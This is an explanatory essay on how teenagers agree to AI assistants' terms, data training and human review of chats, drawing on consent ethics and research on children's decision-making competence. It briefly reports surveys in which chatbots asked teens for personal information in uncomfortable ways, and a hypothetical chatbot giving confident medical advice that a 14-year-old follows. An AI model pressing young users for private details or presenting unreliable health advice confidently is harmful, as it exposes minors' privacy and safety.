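# How AI assistants can explain themselves so that teenagers understand what they agree to

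## AI assistants, young users and what they agree to

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language and can continue the conversation for as long as the user likes. ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic) are among the best known. Most people call them chatbots. Some companies sell companion chatbots, which they market for friendship or romance. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, finds little point in separating these from general-purpose assistants for policy purposes, since people turn to both for company.

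Teenagers who use an AI assistant, like all its users, agree to several things, some by tapping a button and some just by continuing to use it. Whether they know what they are agreeing to depends a good deal on what the company and the adults around them have explained, and on whether they understood the explanation.

### How an assistant produces a reply

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that predicts which words are likely to come next. A developer trains the model on a huge amount of text, using software that adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its predictions. To write a reply, the model predicts a small piece of text, adds it to the text so far, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The model uses statistics to produce text that reads like a person's writing, and JCOTS points out that even the developers cannot know in advance how a chatbot will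 answer a given question.

The user's message is only part of the text the model works from. Developers usually put instructions before the conversation, where the user doesn't see them, to set the tone and the limits. They also train models to behave in particular ways. OpenAI publishes its principles in its Model Spec, which has a section for users under 18. Under those principles, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a minor or imply that it has feelings. A teenager and an adult who type the same words may therefore get different answers.

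The product is the app built around the model, including its sign-up screens, settings, filters and warnings. It may also have a memory, which stores details from earlier conversations, such as a name, a home town or a family member. The product adds these details to the model's input later, so that the assistant seems to remember them.

Training on conversations, in which the developer uses what users have typed to improve its models, is separate from memory. Switching off memory does not necessarily stop it. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default.

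### How many teenagers use assistants, and for what

In the United States, 77% of teenagers have used AI in their free time and 47% do so at least once a week, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). These are the best recent figures and come from a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that studies children's media use. Use starts early: 36% of 9-year-olds had tried AI, as had 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds.

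Other American surveys range from 60% to 90%, and part of that spread comes from who was surveyed and when. The highest figure, 90%, comes from the JED Foundation, a mental health charity that surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 in schools, as reported in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Common Sense Media asked about use in free time, which leaves out pupils who use chatbots only in class. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found 64% among 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, as reported in Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*, but it surveyed them in autumn 2025, so its figure is now a year old.

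What teenagers do with assistants matters more for the question of agreement, and the surveys differ much more on this. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that the most common uses were looking for information (57%) and getting help with schoolwork (54%), while 47% used them for fun. Only 12% had sought emotional support or advice. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who study online harm to young people, found a far higher figure among 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI* reports that 60.2% of their sample had used a chatbot, and 49.2% of those users had gone to one for emotional or mental health support. That is about 30% of all the teenagers surveyed, two and a half times Pew's share.

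The JED Foundation's figure is higher still, with nearly two-thirds using chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That category is broad enough that it would presumably include a 17-year-old in Massachusetts who told NPR that she turns to a chatbot when she is "overwhelmed with a bunch of tasks" and wants help putting them in order. It is therefore uncertain how many teenagers confide in assistants, though even Pew's 12% is about one American teenager in eight.

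### The ages the companies set

Each company sets a minimum age in its terms, which can be higher in some countries because of legal ages of consent. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require ChatGPT users to be at least 13, or older where their country's law requires it, and to have a parent's or guardian's permission if they are under 18. The *Europe Terms of Use* also require teenagers to ask their parent to read the terms with them.

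Google sets no single minimum age for Gemini. Parents can switch it on for a child under 13 through Family Link, Google's parental control app, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Young people can manage their own Google Account from age 13 in most countries, but from 14 in Austria and South Korea, 15 in the Czech Republic and Vietnam, and 16 in Bulgaria and Croatia. Anthropic requires users of Claude to be at least 18.

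These rules set who may use the product but give little information about who actually uses it. OpenAI estimates users' ages rather than verifying them, using signals such as the kinds of questions they ask, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). OpenAI has said it will treat a user as under 18 when the estimate is uncertain.

### From sign-up to a personal conversation

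Hanna, a hypothetical 14-year-old in Ohio, wants help with algebra and signs up for ChatGPT. She gives her real age, and OpenAI automatically places her in ChatGPT for Teens, the version it launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17.

Hanna, who wanted help with algebra, has already made her first agreement. The American terms contain the sentence "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms." They require her to have a parent's permission, but she will only know this if she reads them or someone tells her. They also commit her to settling disputes through private arbitration and giving up a jury trial, unless she fills in a form within 30 days of opening the account. Contract law determines whether such a promise binds a 14-year-old.

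She makes her second agreement by doing nothing. OpenAI may use what she types to train its models unless she opts out, and the clause makes no exception for users under 18. The instructions for opting out are in a separate article. She doesn't look for them, so the setting stays on. King and colleagues found that four of the six developers they examined appeared to include children's chats in training.

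A few weeks later, the night before a test, Hanna starts asking for reassurance, as some real teenagers do. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grade average would hold up. Hanna also writes about her parents' arguments and a friend who has stopped eating. No new terms appear, because under the contract these messages are "Input", just like the algebra. But they are more personal, and some of what she shares is about people who never signed up for anything. If memory is on, the product may bring up these details in a later conversation. If she and a parent have linked their accounts, OpenAI may alert the parent in what it calls limited high-risk situations.

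Chatbots sometimes prompt teenagers to disclose personal information. In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, 32.3% of the chatbot users said that a chatbot had asked them for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable.

Hanna then asks whether she can skip a dose of a medicine that makes her drowsy, gets a confident reply, and skips it. OpenAI's terms also include a warning not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice, introduced with the words "When you use our Services you understand and agree". The contract therefore treated her as having understood the warning from the day she signed up, weeks before she had any use for it, whether or not she understood it.

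### Consent, assent, contract and carrying on

People use "agree" for several different things, some of which require much more of a person than others, so Hanna did not necessarily consent four times.

People give informed consent when they are able to decide, have been told the relevant facts, and give their permission voluntarily. Assent is a minor's own agreement, given alongside the legal permission of a parent or guardian. Both depend on the person's state of mind, and what makes a teenager's agreement count is a separate question. A person can generally accept a contract through an outward act alone, such as ticking a box, even if they have read nothing.

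Companies can also infer agreement from the fact that someone keeps using a product, which requires even less of the user. Under OpenAI's European terms, a contract forms when users confirm that they accept the terms "or when you otherwise use the Services". When OpenAI changes its terms, users who disagree must stop using the product, so those who continue have accepted the new version. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users' position, but under its American terms any other change takes effect as soon as the company posts it.

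Little of what Hanna did meets these definitions. When she signed up, she did what the company treats as accepting a contract. This could also have been assent if a parent had given permission and she had known what she was joining. The training setting is a case of carrying on, and her silence is equally consistent with not minding and not knowing that the switch exists. Confiding in the assistant was her most deliberate act, and quite possibly a fully voluntary one, but choosing to tell it about her parents is not permission for everything a company might later do with the story. When she skipped the medicine, she didn't think she was agreeing to anything, and she didn't know about the risk she was taking.

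King and colleagues cite research showing that consumers rarely read privacy policies and would need hundreds of hours to do so. This is a reason to doubt that even an adult's click amounts to informed consent, but it doesn't make Hanna's consent any more informed. When the user is a minor, the company also requires a second person's permission, and there is more doubt about how well the user could have weighed up the facts even if she had them.

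### Three things to explain, and who can explain them

Hanna lacked a fairly specific piece of knowledge at each point. Before leaving the setting on, she needed to know what happens to her data. Before confiding in the assistant, she also needed some idea of what it was. Before skipping the medicine, she needed to know what the assistant cannot do, and in particular that a fluent answer may be wrong.

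Google asks parents to get across much the same points before a child under 13 uses Gemini: that it isn't a person and cannot feel emotions, that the child shouldn't type in an address or a school's name, and that it can present false information as fact. When an assistant, or the product around it, gives users such information about itself, the term is self-disclosure. (In psychology the same word means a person confiding in someone, which is a different matter.)

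The model itself can give explanations during a conversation, so Hanna could ask what happens to her messages as soon as she starts to wonder, and ask again if she didn't understand the answer. But the model produces statements about itself the same way it produces everything else, so they can be wrong too. The model's manner also matters. Google warns parents that Gemini "can feel like a human" and that its replies can seem overly encouraging, and a child who has just had such a reply may not give much weight to a reminder that nobody wrote it.

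Interface designers can put a fixed explanation where it is needed. ChatGPT for Teens has an introduction written for teenagers, cues that identify ChatGPT as AI, and a reminder about private or sensitive images when a teenager uploads a picture. The upload reminder is a just-in-time notice, a short explanation shown when it becomes relevant. Because the company controls the wording, the notice is more dependable than text the model generates, but it has to be short and can't answer a follow-up question. Little is known about how well such measures protect young people. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 empirical studies of young people and AI, and found that for most risks researchers had only proposed protections, and that they had built few protections and tested even fewer.

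Policy documents can cover everything, and the company holds its users to them, but they are scattered. When King and colleagues looked, OpenAI alone relied on at least six separate policies to govern its use of chats. Its terms describe the privacy policy as an important document that users should read, but state that it is not part of the terms.

That leaves parents and schools, who know the teenager and can notice when he or she doesn't understand. Companies rely on them heavily. Google leaves the explaining to parents, and OpenAI requires their permission. But parents can explain only the products they know about, and OpenAI's parental controls work only if parent and teenager both opt in. Teachers reach pupils whose parents never get involved. OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* tells teachers that when they use ChatGPT with children under 13, an adult must do the typing. Pupils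 aged 13 and over may type for themselves, and much of the explanation they get then has to come from what is on the screen.

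## When a teenager's agreement is meaningful

Most of the thinking about what makes an agreement meaningful comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers need permission before they do things to people's bodies. Faden and Beauchamp, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), used the term "informed consent" only for treatment and research. Some later philosophers apply the ideas more widely. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), argues from operations and drug trials but intends the conclusions to hold for other kinds of consent, such as ticking a box to say you have read the terms and conditions.

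Joel, a hypothetical 15-year-old, has ticked that box for a chatbot. He knows that software writes the replies, and he has concluded that nobody sees what he writes. But the company lets staff and contractors read a sample of chats to check for abuse and improve the model. It discloses this in a paragraph of its privacy policy, which Joel didn't read. Last week he told the chatbot that he thinks he is gay, which he hasn't told anyone else.

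### Five conditions and two kinds of consent

Writers on consent usually list five conditions: competence (the ability to decide), disclosure, understanding of the facts, voluntariness and an actual decision. *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent* (Beauchamp, 2017) has a longer list, which separates deciding in favour of a plan from authorising somebody to carry it out.

Competence always means competence to do a particular thing, and the abilities it depends on come in degrees, so any rule has to set a cut-off. Joel is probably above it, since Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015), in *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children from the age of twelve*, found that children over about 11 could generally decide whether to join medical research. Nobody forced him to sign up, and he did tap the button, but there is one point he doesn't understand.

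Whether a teenager's agreement is meaningful depends on which of two meanings of "informed consent" applies. In the first, which Faden and Beauchamp called autonomous authorisation, a person who substantially understands a proposal, and whom nobody else substantially controls, intentionally gives somebody permission to go ahead. Going along with the proposal is not enough, because the person must know that he or she is handing over a right to act and taking on some of the responsibility for what follows. The second, effective consent, is whatever satisfies an institution's rules.

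A person can give either kind of consent without the other. In one of their examples, 19-year-old Carol agrees after careful discussion to give a kidney to her twin sister, in a state where nobody can consent to surgery before 21. Her decision is substantially autonomous but has no legal effect. They also describe a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even when the patient had not. Similarly, a thoughtful 15-year-old may know exactly what she is permitting and still need a parent's permission. Joel may have followed every rule the company set without authorising anyone to read about his sexuality.

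Faden and Beauchamp thought people should judge consent rules by how well they track autonomous authorisation. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more real authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer agreements that only look like them. By that measure, a sign-up screen that records Joel's tap as permission for human review follows a bad rule, even if it signs up many users.

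### How much a person has to understand

The simplest argument for requiring comprehension is that disclosure would otherwise be pointless. A surgeon who needs an operation can consent without having it explained to her, which suggests that consent depends on understanding and that disclosure is just the usual way to provide it. People also use consent to protect their interests and live by their own values, and they can't do either with facts they don't understand. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), attribute to Faden and Beauchamp the view that people must understand whatever they would consider relevant to their decision. On that view, Joel's consent isn't valid if he would have kept quiet had he known about the reviewers.

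Dougherty's argument is stronger because it holds even when everyone has explained all they could. A medic finds a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. The medic can pull the refugee out now, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. They share no language, so the medic gestures, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has done everything possible to explain, but the thumbs-up isn't enough, because the refugee knows neither the risk of paralysis nor the alternative. Dougherty concludes that people must understand the major risks and benefits of what they agree to, as well as the alternatives, however hard the other side has tried to explain them.

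Smaller facts are different, because people who had a fair chance to learn them and didn't bother are responsible for not knowing them. Dougherty applies this to terms and conditions, provided they are "of reasonable length". Joel's responsibility therefore depends on how important it was to know about the reviewers. It mattered little while he was asking about algebra. Once he wrote about being gay, it was probably the most important thing he could have known about the product, and ticking a box weeks earlier could hardly make him responsible for not knowing it.

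Some lawyers want the law to move in this direction. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that a doctor's duty to disclose the risks, benefits and alternatives should include making sure patients understand them.

Many people would not meet a requirement to understand what they agree to. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study was already proven to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. About 64% didn't identify that taking part carried extra risks. These patients were adults with good reason to pay attention. If consent requires comprehension, much medical research is going ahead without valid consent.

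Gopal Sreenivasan thinks this counts against requiring comprehension, not against the research. In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), a version of an argument he first published in 2003, he holds that consent can be "perfectly valid" when the participant hasn't understood what the researchers had to disclose. He thinks the usual view mistakes comprehension for a minimum requirement, when it is something to aim for, and makes researchers wholly responsible for producing it. Since requiring comprehension would stop valuable studies, he argues, the requirement needs a strong reason. The obvious reason is that understanding lets people protect their interests, but he argues that a participant's interests are safe whether or not she understands if an independent committee has approved the trial and its likely benefits to her outweigh its risks.

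Bromwich replies in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* (2014) that this argument applies to very few trials, because research nearly always adds blood tests, scans or biopsies that don't benefit the patient. It doesn't apply to the chatbot either, because no independent committee has weighed the benefits of human review for Joel against its risks to him, and much of the benefit goes to the company and its other users.

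Bromwich also denies that ignorant consent and ignorant refusal are equivalent. A patient who refuses an operation out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has wronged her. If she agrees out of ignorance, the surgeon who operates intrudes on her body without valid permission. Similarly, if Joel had refused the chatbot because of a groundless fear, he would have missed some help with his homework. Sreenivasan's argument suggests another source of protection, however. Joel's ignorance would matter less if an outside body had examined the review programme and found it safe for 15-year-olds.

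In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill start from the ordinary norms that forbid people to cut one another open, lock one another up or pry into one another's affairs. Consent sets aside one of these norms in a limited and specific way, while the others still apply. They don't regard consent as primarily an exercise of autonomy, and they deny that it can be fully specific or explicit, but it does require communication between the two sides. Joel therefore wouldn't need to know how many chats the reviewers see or which contractor employs them. But he can hardly have set aside the norm against strangers reading his private messages without knowing that anyone was asking him to.

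How much a teenager has to understand is less clear. Dougherty takes Manson and O'Neill to require that people understand everything the other side must disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* attributes a less demanding argument to them, that to restore trust and deter abuse, people need only easy access to the information when they suspect something. A link to the privacy policy might be enough on the encyclopedia's reading but would fall well short on Dougherty's.

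Millum and Bromwich give the shortest list of what a person must understand in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018). She must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. The list doesn't include risks or purposes. Their argument compares two versions of a drug trial. In the first, the doctor knows of risks A and B and discloses both. In the second, she also knows of risk C but discloses only A and B. The patient understands the same facts in both versions, but his consent seems invalid only in the second, so the fault must lie in what the doctor did. She took control of his decision by withholding a fact that she had reason to think he would care about.

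Understanding "what she is consenting to" is quite a demanding requirement. A doctor asks Vincent whether she may put a needle in his arm for a biopsy. He is thinking of the thin needle used in blood tests, but the biopsy needle is much wider. He has consented to the wide needle if he took her to mean any medical needle, even though it will surprise him, but not if he took her to mean only the thin kind. His permission covers only what they both understood her words to mean. When Joel agreed that the company could use his conversations, he took this to mean that software would process them, so on this account he permitted only processing by software.

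Dougherty raises the difficulty that people can apparently consent to a surprise without knowing what it will be. Plausibly, they have a rough range of surprises in mind and could fairly complain if they got a punch. Similarly, an open-ended clause, such as one allowing a company to use chats to improve its services, would cover the sort of thing a 15-year-old could have had in mind, and Joel didn't have human readers in mind.

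Millum and Bromwich are much stricter about disclosure. The party asking for consent must share whatever it knows, has reason to think relevant and could reasonably be expected to mention, in a form the other person can understand. A researcher who explains a trial in English to somebody she knows speaks only Spanish has not met this requirement. They think that people who keep using a method of explanation known to fail, when better ones exist, risk the same fault. They single out consent forms that look like online terms and conditions, because people have learned to click "Agree" on those without reading them. Writing the form at a lower reading level wouldn't by itself fix that.

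The philosophers disagree less about Joel than about cancer patients. Only consent that is effective, in the sense of satisfying the rules, clearly excuses the company. They disagree again about a teenager who knows that people may read her chats but has never thought about what could follow. Dougherty might say that she hasn't validly consented. Millum and Bromwich would say that she has, but they accept a further duty to help people decide well, which grows with the stakes. Their example is Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a brain implant. They think it would be wrong to enrol him even though he may have understood enough to consent.

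### Whether notices can do this work

All of these accounts assume that explaining things to people can work. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure mostly doesn't work. It succeeds only if lawmakers pick the right facts, companies present them well, and people then notice, read, understand and use them, and at least one of these steps usually fails. Most people dislike making decisions about unfamiliar subjects, and a notice that would be bearable on its own reaches them among hundreds of others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think shortening a notice doesn't help much, because the subjects are complicated and a short notice leaves the complications out.

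In *Murky Consent* (2024), privacy law scholar Daniel Solove similarly argues that consent to the use of personal data is mostly a fiction, whether the law infers it from silence or demands a click. He would keep consent but have the law treat it as murky, somewhere between consent and no consent. Such consent would give a company only a weak and limited licence, and the company would have to ask properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks.

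There is good reason to publish a long policy, since people other than Joel read it too, but that doesn't show that Joel agreed to it. Dougherty points out that disclosure makes it easier to hold professionals to account, whether or not it helps anyone decide. King and colleagues could compare six AI developers' privacy policies only because the companies had published them.

The worst failures involve notices that try to cover everything. American research rules now require consent forms to begin with a concise presentation of the key information, and Millum and Bromwich would include in it what people must understand plus what they would want and expect to know. If a notice said "People may read some of your chats", Joel could easily see why it mattered to him. He might not notice the sentence, though, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly answer that every company will want its own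 short warning. Only testing can settle whether teenagers would take in such a sentence.

Their criticism is hardest to answer where people couldn't use a fact even if they understood it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of research on anonymised health records, where the main risk is a security breach. Few patients can judge that risk, so asking for their consent does little to protect them, and laws and technical safeguards would protect them better. Few teenagers could judge how well a chatbot company protects its servers, either.

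Solove's duties would help there if somebody enforces them. They help less in deciding whether a reviewer may open Joel's chat, because that is a yes-or-no choice. If one plain sentence could get a clear answer from him, the company has little excuse for relying on a murky one.

### Agreement under pressure

Suppose the company does put those seven words on the screen, and Joel understands them perfectly. His school then makes the chatbot compulsory for history coursework, and he taps "Agree" because he will fail otherwise. He has all the facts, but he hasn't authorised anything. Faden and Beauchamp illustrate the difference between authorising and submitting with a child who yields to a spanking from the school principal. Understanding and freedom from control are separate conditions for authorisation, and more of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other.

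Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are, or should be, unless they agree. The threat of a failing mark arguably fits, because pupils should be able to get an education without handing their messages to a company. Nobody has to state the threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient whose own doctor invites him to join a study, and who fears his care will suffer if he declines. Many people doubt that such consent is voluntary, even when the doctor intended no threat. Pupils are in much the same position when a teacher calls the chatbot optional but will also be marking their coursework.

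Pressure from the school undermines a student's consent to the company just as pressure from the company itself would. Dougherty argues that consent requires a minimum of freedom, no matter who takes that freedom away, and that anyone who knows it is missing can't appeal to the agreement. A company that supplies its chatbot to schools as a compulsory tool can hardly claim not to know that students aren't free to refuse it.

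A teenager who refuses the terms usually has to go without the product, which makes their consent harder to judge. But a lack of decent alternatives can't invalidate consent by itself. If it did, nobody could consent to an unpleasant drug that was their only chance of survival. The philosophers Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, ask whether the offer itself unfairly reduces the person's options. A company that offers Joel a free chatbot, on condition that people may read some chats, hasn't reduced his options, because he had no chatbot before. But if the company changes its terms a year later and he must accept them or lose his saved work and conversations, it is threatening to take away something he already has and relies on.

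The encyclopedia also describes poor patients who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. If the researchers offer the drug whether or not patients join, the patients' decision about the trial seems freer. Similarly, a company could let teenagers keep using the assistant if they refuse to let it use their chats for training, and a school could set another task for the same marks. Some practices, such as checking chats for signs of danger, can't be optional. The company should explain that these apply to everyone who uses the product, and not present them as a choice.

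### A working standard

Philosophers haven't settled how much people must understand about risk, but a standard for teenagers doesn't have to wait for them. It can take Millum and Bromwich's short list as the minimum and add Dougherty's major risks and alternatives where the stakes are high. For an AI assistant, a teenager should grasp that:

- they are agreeing to something, and what counts as agreeing, whether that is tapping a button, leaving a setting on or just carrying on;
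- they can refuse or stop, how to do it, and what they would lose;
- the replies come from a program, and no person is writing them;
- the company receives what they type, and may keep it, train on it, let people read some of it or, in some cases, alert a parent;
- a confident answer can be wrong, so a decision about health or safety needs another source.

Besides knowing these facts, Joel needs to appreciate them, which means seeing that they apply to him and what they could mean in his life. He might agree that companies read chats but never connect this with what he wrote last week. A sentence at sign-up may be enough for a teenager who wants help with algebra, but one who is about to confide in the assistant needs a reminder, at that moment, of who might read the chat. A parent's permission may also be legally necessary, but the teenager still needs to know these facts.

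By this standard, Joel has agreed to let software process his messages but not to let people read them. If he learns about the reviewers, can explain in his own words what they do, and freely chooses to carry on, he has also agreed to let them read what he writes from then on.

Some matters shouldn't rest on a teenager's consent. Joel can't inspect the company's security or find out how the assistant treats a user in danger, so the company and its regulators have to be responsible for both. A school that requires the tool should take responsibility for that decision instead of asking its pupils to click "agree". No agreement should take away a teenager's right to leave, just as a patient arguably can't sign away the right to withdraw from a trial. Users also can't give permission on behalf of other people. Hanna, the 14-year-old who wrote to ChatGPT about a friend who had stopped eating,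 could choose to share her own troubles, but she couldn't waive her friend's privacy. Rules that apply whatever Hanna agreed to have to determine what the company may do with the friend's story.

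## How the ability to give informed consent develops

Hanna and Joel can meet that standard only if they have the mental abilities it requires. Psychologists and doctors have studied those abilities in young people for more than forty years, mostly to find out when a child can agree to medical treatment or join a drug trial. Their results are fairly encouraging about what a 13-year-old can understand when somebody explains it properly, but they are a weaker guide to what a 13-year-old understands when alone with a phone.

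### The four abilities

Most researchers follow the American psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, who divided decision-making capacity into understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. All four are involved in a decision Hanna faced without noticing: whether to let OpenAI train its models on her messages.

Understanding means grasping the facts. Hanna understands if she can explain in her own words that the company may use what she types to improve its models, and that she can switch this off.

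For appreciation, Hanna would also need to realise that "what she types" includes what she wrote about her parents' arguments.

Reasoning means comparing the options by their consequences. Hanna could leave the setting on, turn it off, or leave it on and keep her family out of the conversation. The test is how she reaches her answer, so she might reason well and still leave it on, perhaps because she wants the product to improve.

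Expressing a choice is the least demanding of the abilities needed for consent. Hanna only has to say what she wants or set the switch herself. Leaving the settings unopened doesn't count as expressing a choice.

The abilities don't all mature at the same age. *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* (Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues, 2017) reviews research on how the brain and mind develop. From about age 5, children have enough language to state a preference. Understanding also takes attention and memory. Attention matures between about 7 and 10, and by 10 to 12 children seem to recall information about as well as adults. Reasoning improves a lot between 8 and 11, though adults remain better than adolescents at spotting risks. Appreciation is the strictest requirement, because it takes abstract thinking about situations that haven't happened yet. The review concludes that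 children can have all four abilities by age 12.

### An interview that scores them

The best-tested way to measure these abilities for research is an interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR). Appelbaum and Grisso published it in 2001 for adults invited to join a study. The interviewer explains the study one section at a time and asks standard questions about what the person has understood, how taking part would affect them, how they compare the options and what they want to do. A rater gives up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice.

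The tool has no overall score or pass mark. A serious weakness in any one ability may be enough for a clinician to conclude that an adult can't consent, so someone who explains the study perfectly but doesn't believe it has anything to do with him could still be judged incapable of consenting.

In *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool*, Hein, Troost and colleagues (2012) described how they adapted the interview for Dutch children. They rewrote it in language a primary-school child could follow, replaced the cards of text with pictures of unfamiliar procedures, and added questions about what the child's parents and friends would think of the decision. The interview takes 15 to 20 minutes, but in the study *because I am something special*, interviews with minors and their parents lasted 35 to 60 minutes, depending partly on how often the interviewer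 had to repeat a question.

### What Hein's team found in 161 patients

In *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR)*, published in 2014, Hein, Troost and colleagues tested the interview on 161 patients aged 6 to 18 at hospitals in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. All the patients were eligible for a real study, so their decisions had consequences. The team compared the interview results with a reference standard, the judgement of experts who knew the four abilities. The experts judged 54 of the children incompetent, compared with 61 based on the interview. By the interview results, children were unlikely to be competent below the age of 9.6 and likely to be competent above 11.2. The best single cutoff was 10.4.

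These ages support only limited conclusions. The team chose 11.2 because 90% of the children who failed the interview were younger than that, but about six who failed were older. About ten of the 100 children who passed were younger than 9.6. The average age was only 10.6, so the sample provides less evidence about 15-year-olds than one might expect from its age range. It also included no adults, so passing meant that the raters judged a child's abilities to be good enough, and Hein and colleagues expect those abilities to keep improving after age 11.2.

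*Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2015) found that age explained about 56% of the variation in which children passed the competence assessment, more than any other factor measured. Intelligence explained another 13%. Experience of illness made no detectable difference. The risk and complexity of the study the children were asked to join also made no detectable difference after the team accounted for age and intelligence. The researchers suggest that clear explanations may have made up for the harder decisions. That would be good news for anyone who writes explanations for teenagers, but only 16 of the children faced a study in the highest risk category, too few to rely on.

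### Disagreement about who is competent

Using experts as the standard is reasonable when nothing better exists, but the experts' judgements and the interview results often disagreed. For a randomly chosen pair of children, one judged competent by the experts and one judged incompetent, the interview scores would rank the two correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The interview also relied on human judgement. It has no pass mark, so a child passed if at least two of three experts who rated the interview judged the child competent. The study therefore compared experts' opinions of an ordinary consent conversation with experts' opinions of a structured one.

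A smaller study, *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2015), used the version of the interview designed for treatment decisions with 17 young patients, whose doctors had offered them a genetic test for an inherited heart disease. Experts who judged the patients' ordinary consent conversations considered 12 of them competent, while 16 were competent according to the interview. In one case, all three people who judged a 9-year-old boy's ordinary conversation found him incompetent, while all three who rated his interview found him competent. The experts judging the ordinary conversations agreed unanimously about only eight of the 17 patients. Structured questions may bring out abilities that a child doesn't show in conversation, or the interview may be too easy to pass. The study was too small to show which explanation is right.

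In the larger study, parents were more likely than the experts to think a child able to decide. Of the 60 children who failed the interview and whose parents gave an opinion, 33 had parents who thought them able. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a parent's permission as a sign that a teenager is ready for a chatbot. Parents can also be stricter than professionals. *A Clinical Study of Competency to Consent to Treatment in Pediatrics* (Billick, Burgert and colleagues, 2001) describes Alderson's study of 120 young people who had orthopaedic surgery. Parents in that study put the age for deciding about treatment at 13.9 on average, health professionals put it at 10.3, and the young people themselves said 14.

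Doctors may also expect more of a patient who refuses treatment than of one who agrees to it. Tanaka, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *Medical staff's sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients*, surveyed 56 cancer doctors in Japan. Among those who gave an age, the average was 12.7 for seeking a patient's own consent and 15.1 for respecting a refusal of treatment. Some of this gap is justified because refusing cancer treatment can be fatal. But Hein and colleagues cite evidence that doctors and researchers tend to judge a child competent when they agree with the child's decision. A company that wants users is similarly tempted to treat a tap on "Agree" as a competent decision.

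The results also depend heavily on the test. Billick and colleagues gave a 19-question test to 69 outpatients aged 5 to 18, and 67 of them passed. Marino (2024), in a review of research on young people's decision-making capacity, describes a study of 72 people aged 13 to 24 who had HIV. All of them reached the researchers' pass mark for appreciation and for expressing a choice, but only about 60% did so for understanding and for reasoning. The researchers took these pass marks from work with adults. An "age of competence" therefore depends partly on how much ability researchers decide is enough.

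### Comparing teenagers with adults

One way round this difficulty is to compare teenagers with the adults whose consent everybody accepts. Weithorn and Campbell (1982), in *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, compared 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. They described imaginary patients with diabetes, epilepsy, depression or bedwetting, and asked which treatment each should have and why. According to Billick and colleagues, the 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds were worse at understanding the information and reasoning about it, but the treatments they preferred were just as reasonable as the adults'.

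The result for the 9-year-olds is a reason not to judge consent by its outcome. A child who turns off training on her chats has probably made a sensible choice, but she may have done it only because a friend did.

The result for the 14-year-olds is less secure than its fame suggests. With 96 people across four ages, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and the participants had nothing at stake. But the result has held up reasonably well. Marino describes a South African study from 2020 that used the same test with 100 healthy people aged 10 to 17 and 25 adults. Those under 12 answered differently from the adults, and the researchers concluded that people of 12 and over could give informed consent. However, under-14s were less likely to give abstract reasons. That could matter more for a privacy setting than for a course of tablets, because most of what a company does with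 a chat is abstract to the person who typed it.

### Cold and hot cognition

All these studies tested people who were fairly calm and had somebody's full attention. Psychologists call thinking in such conditions "cold" cognition. "Hot" cognition is thinking under strong emotion, when people are more likely to act on quick intuition than on considered judgement. Time pressure and the presence of friends can have a similar effect. The two kinds of thinking seem to mature at different ages.

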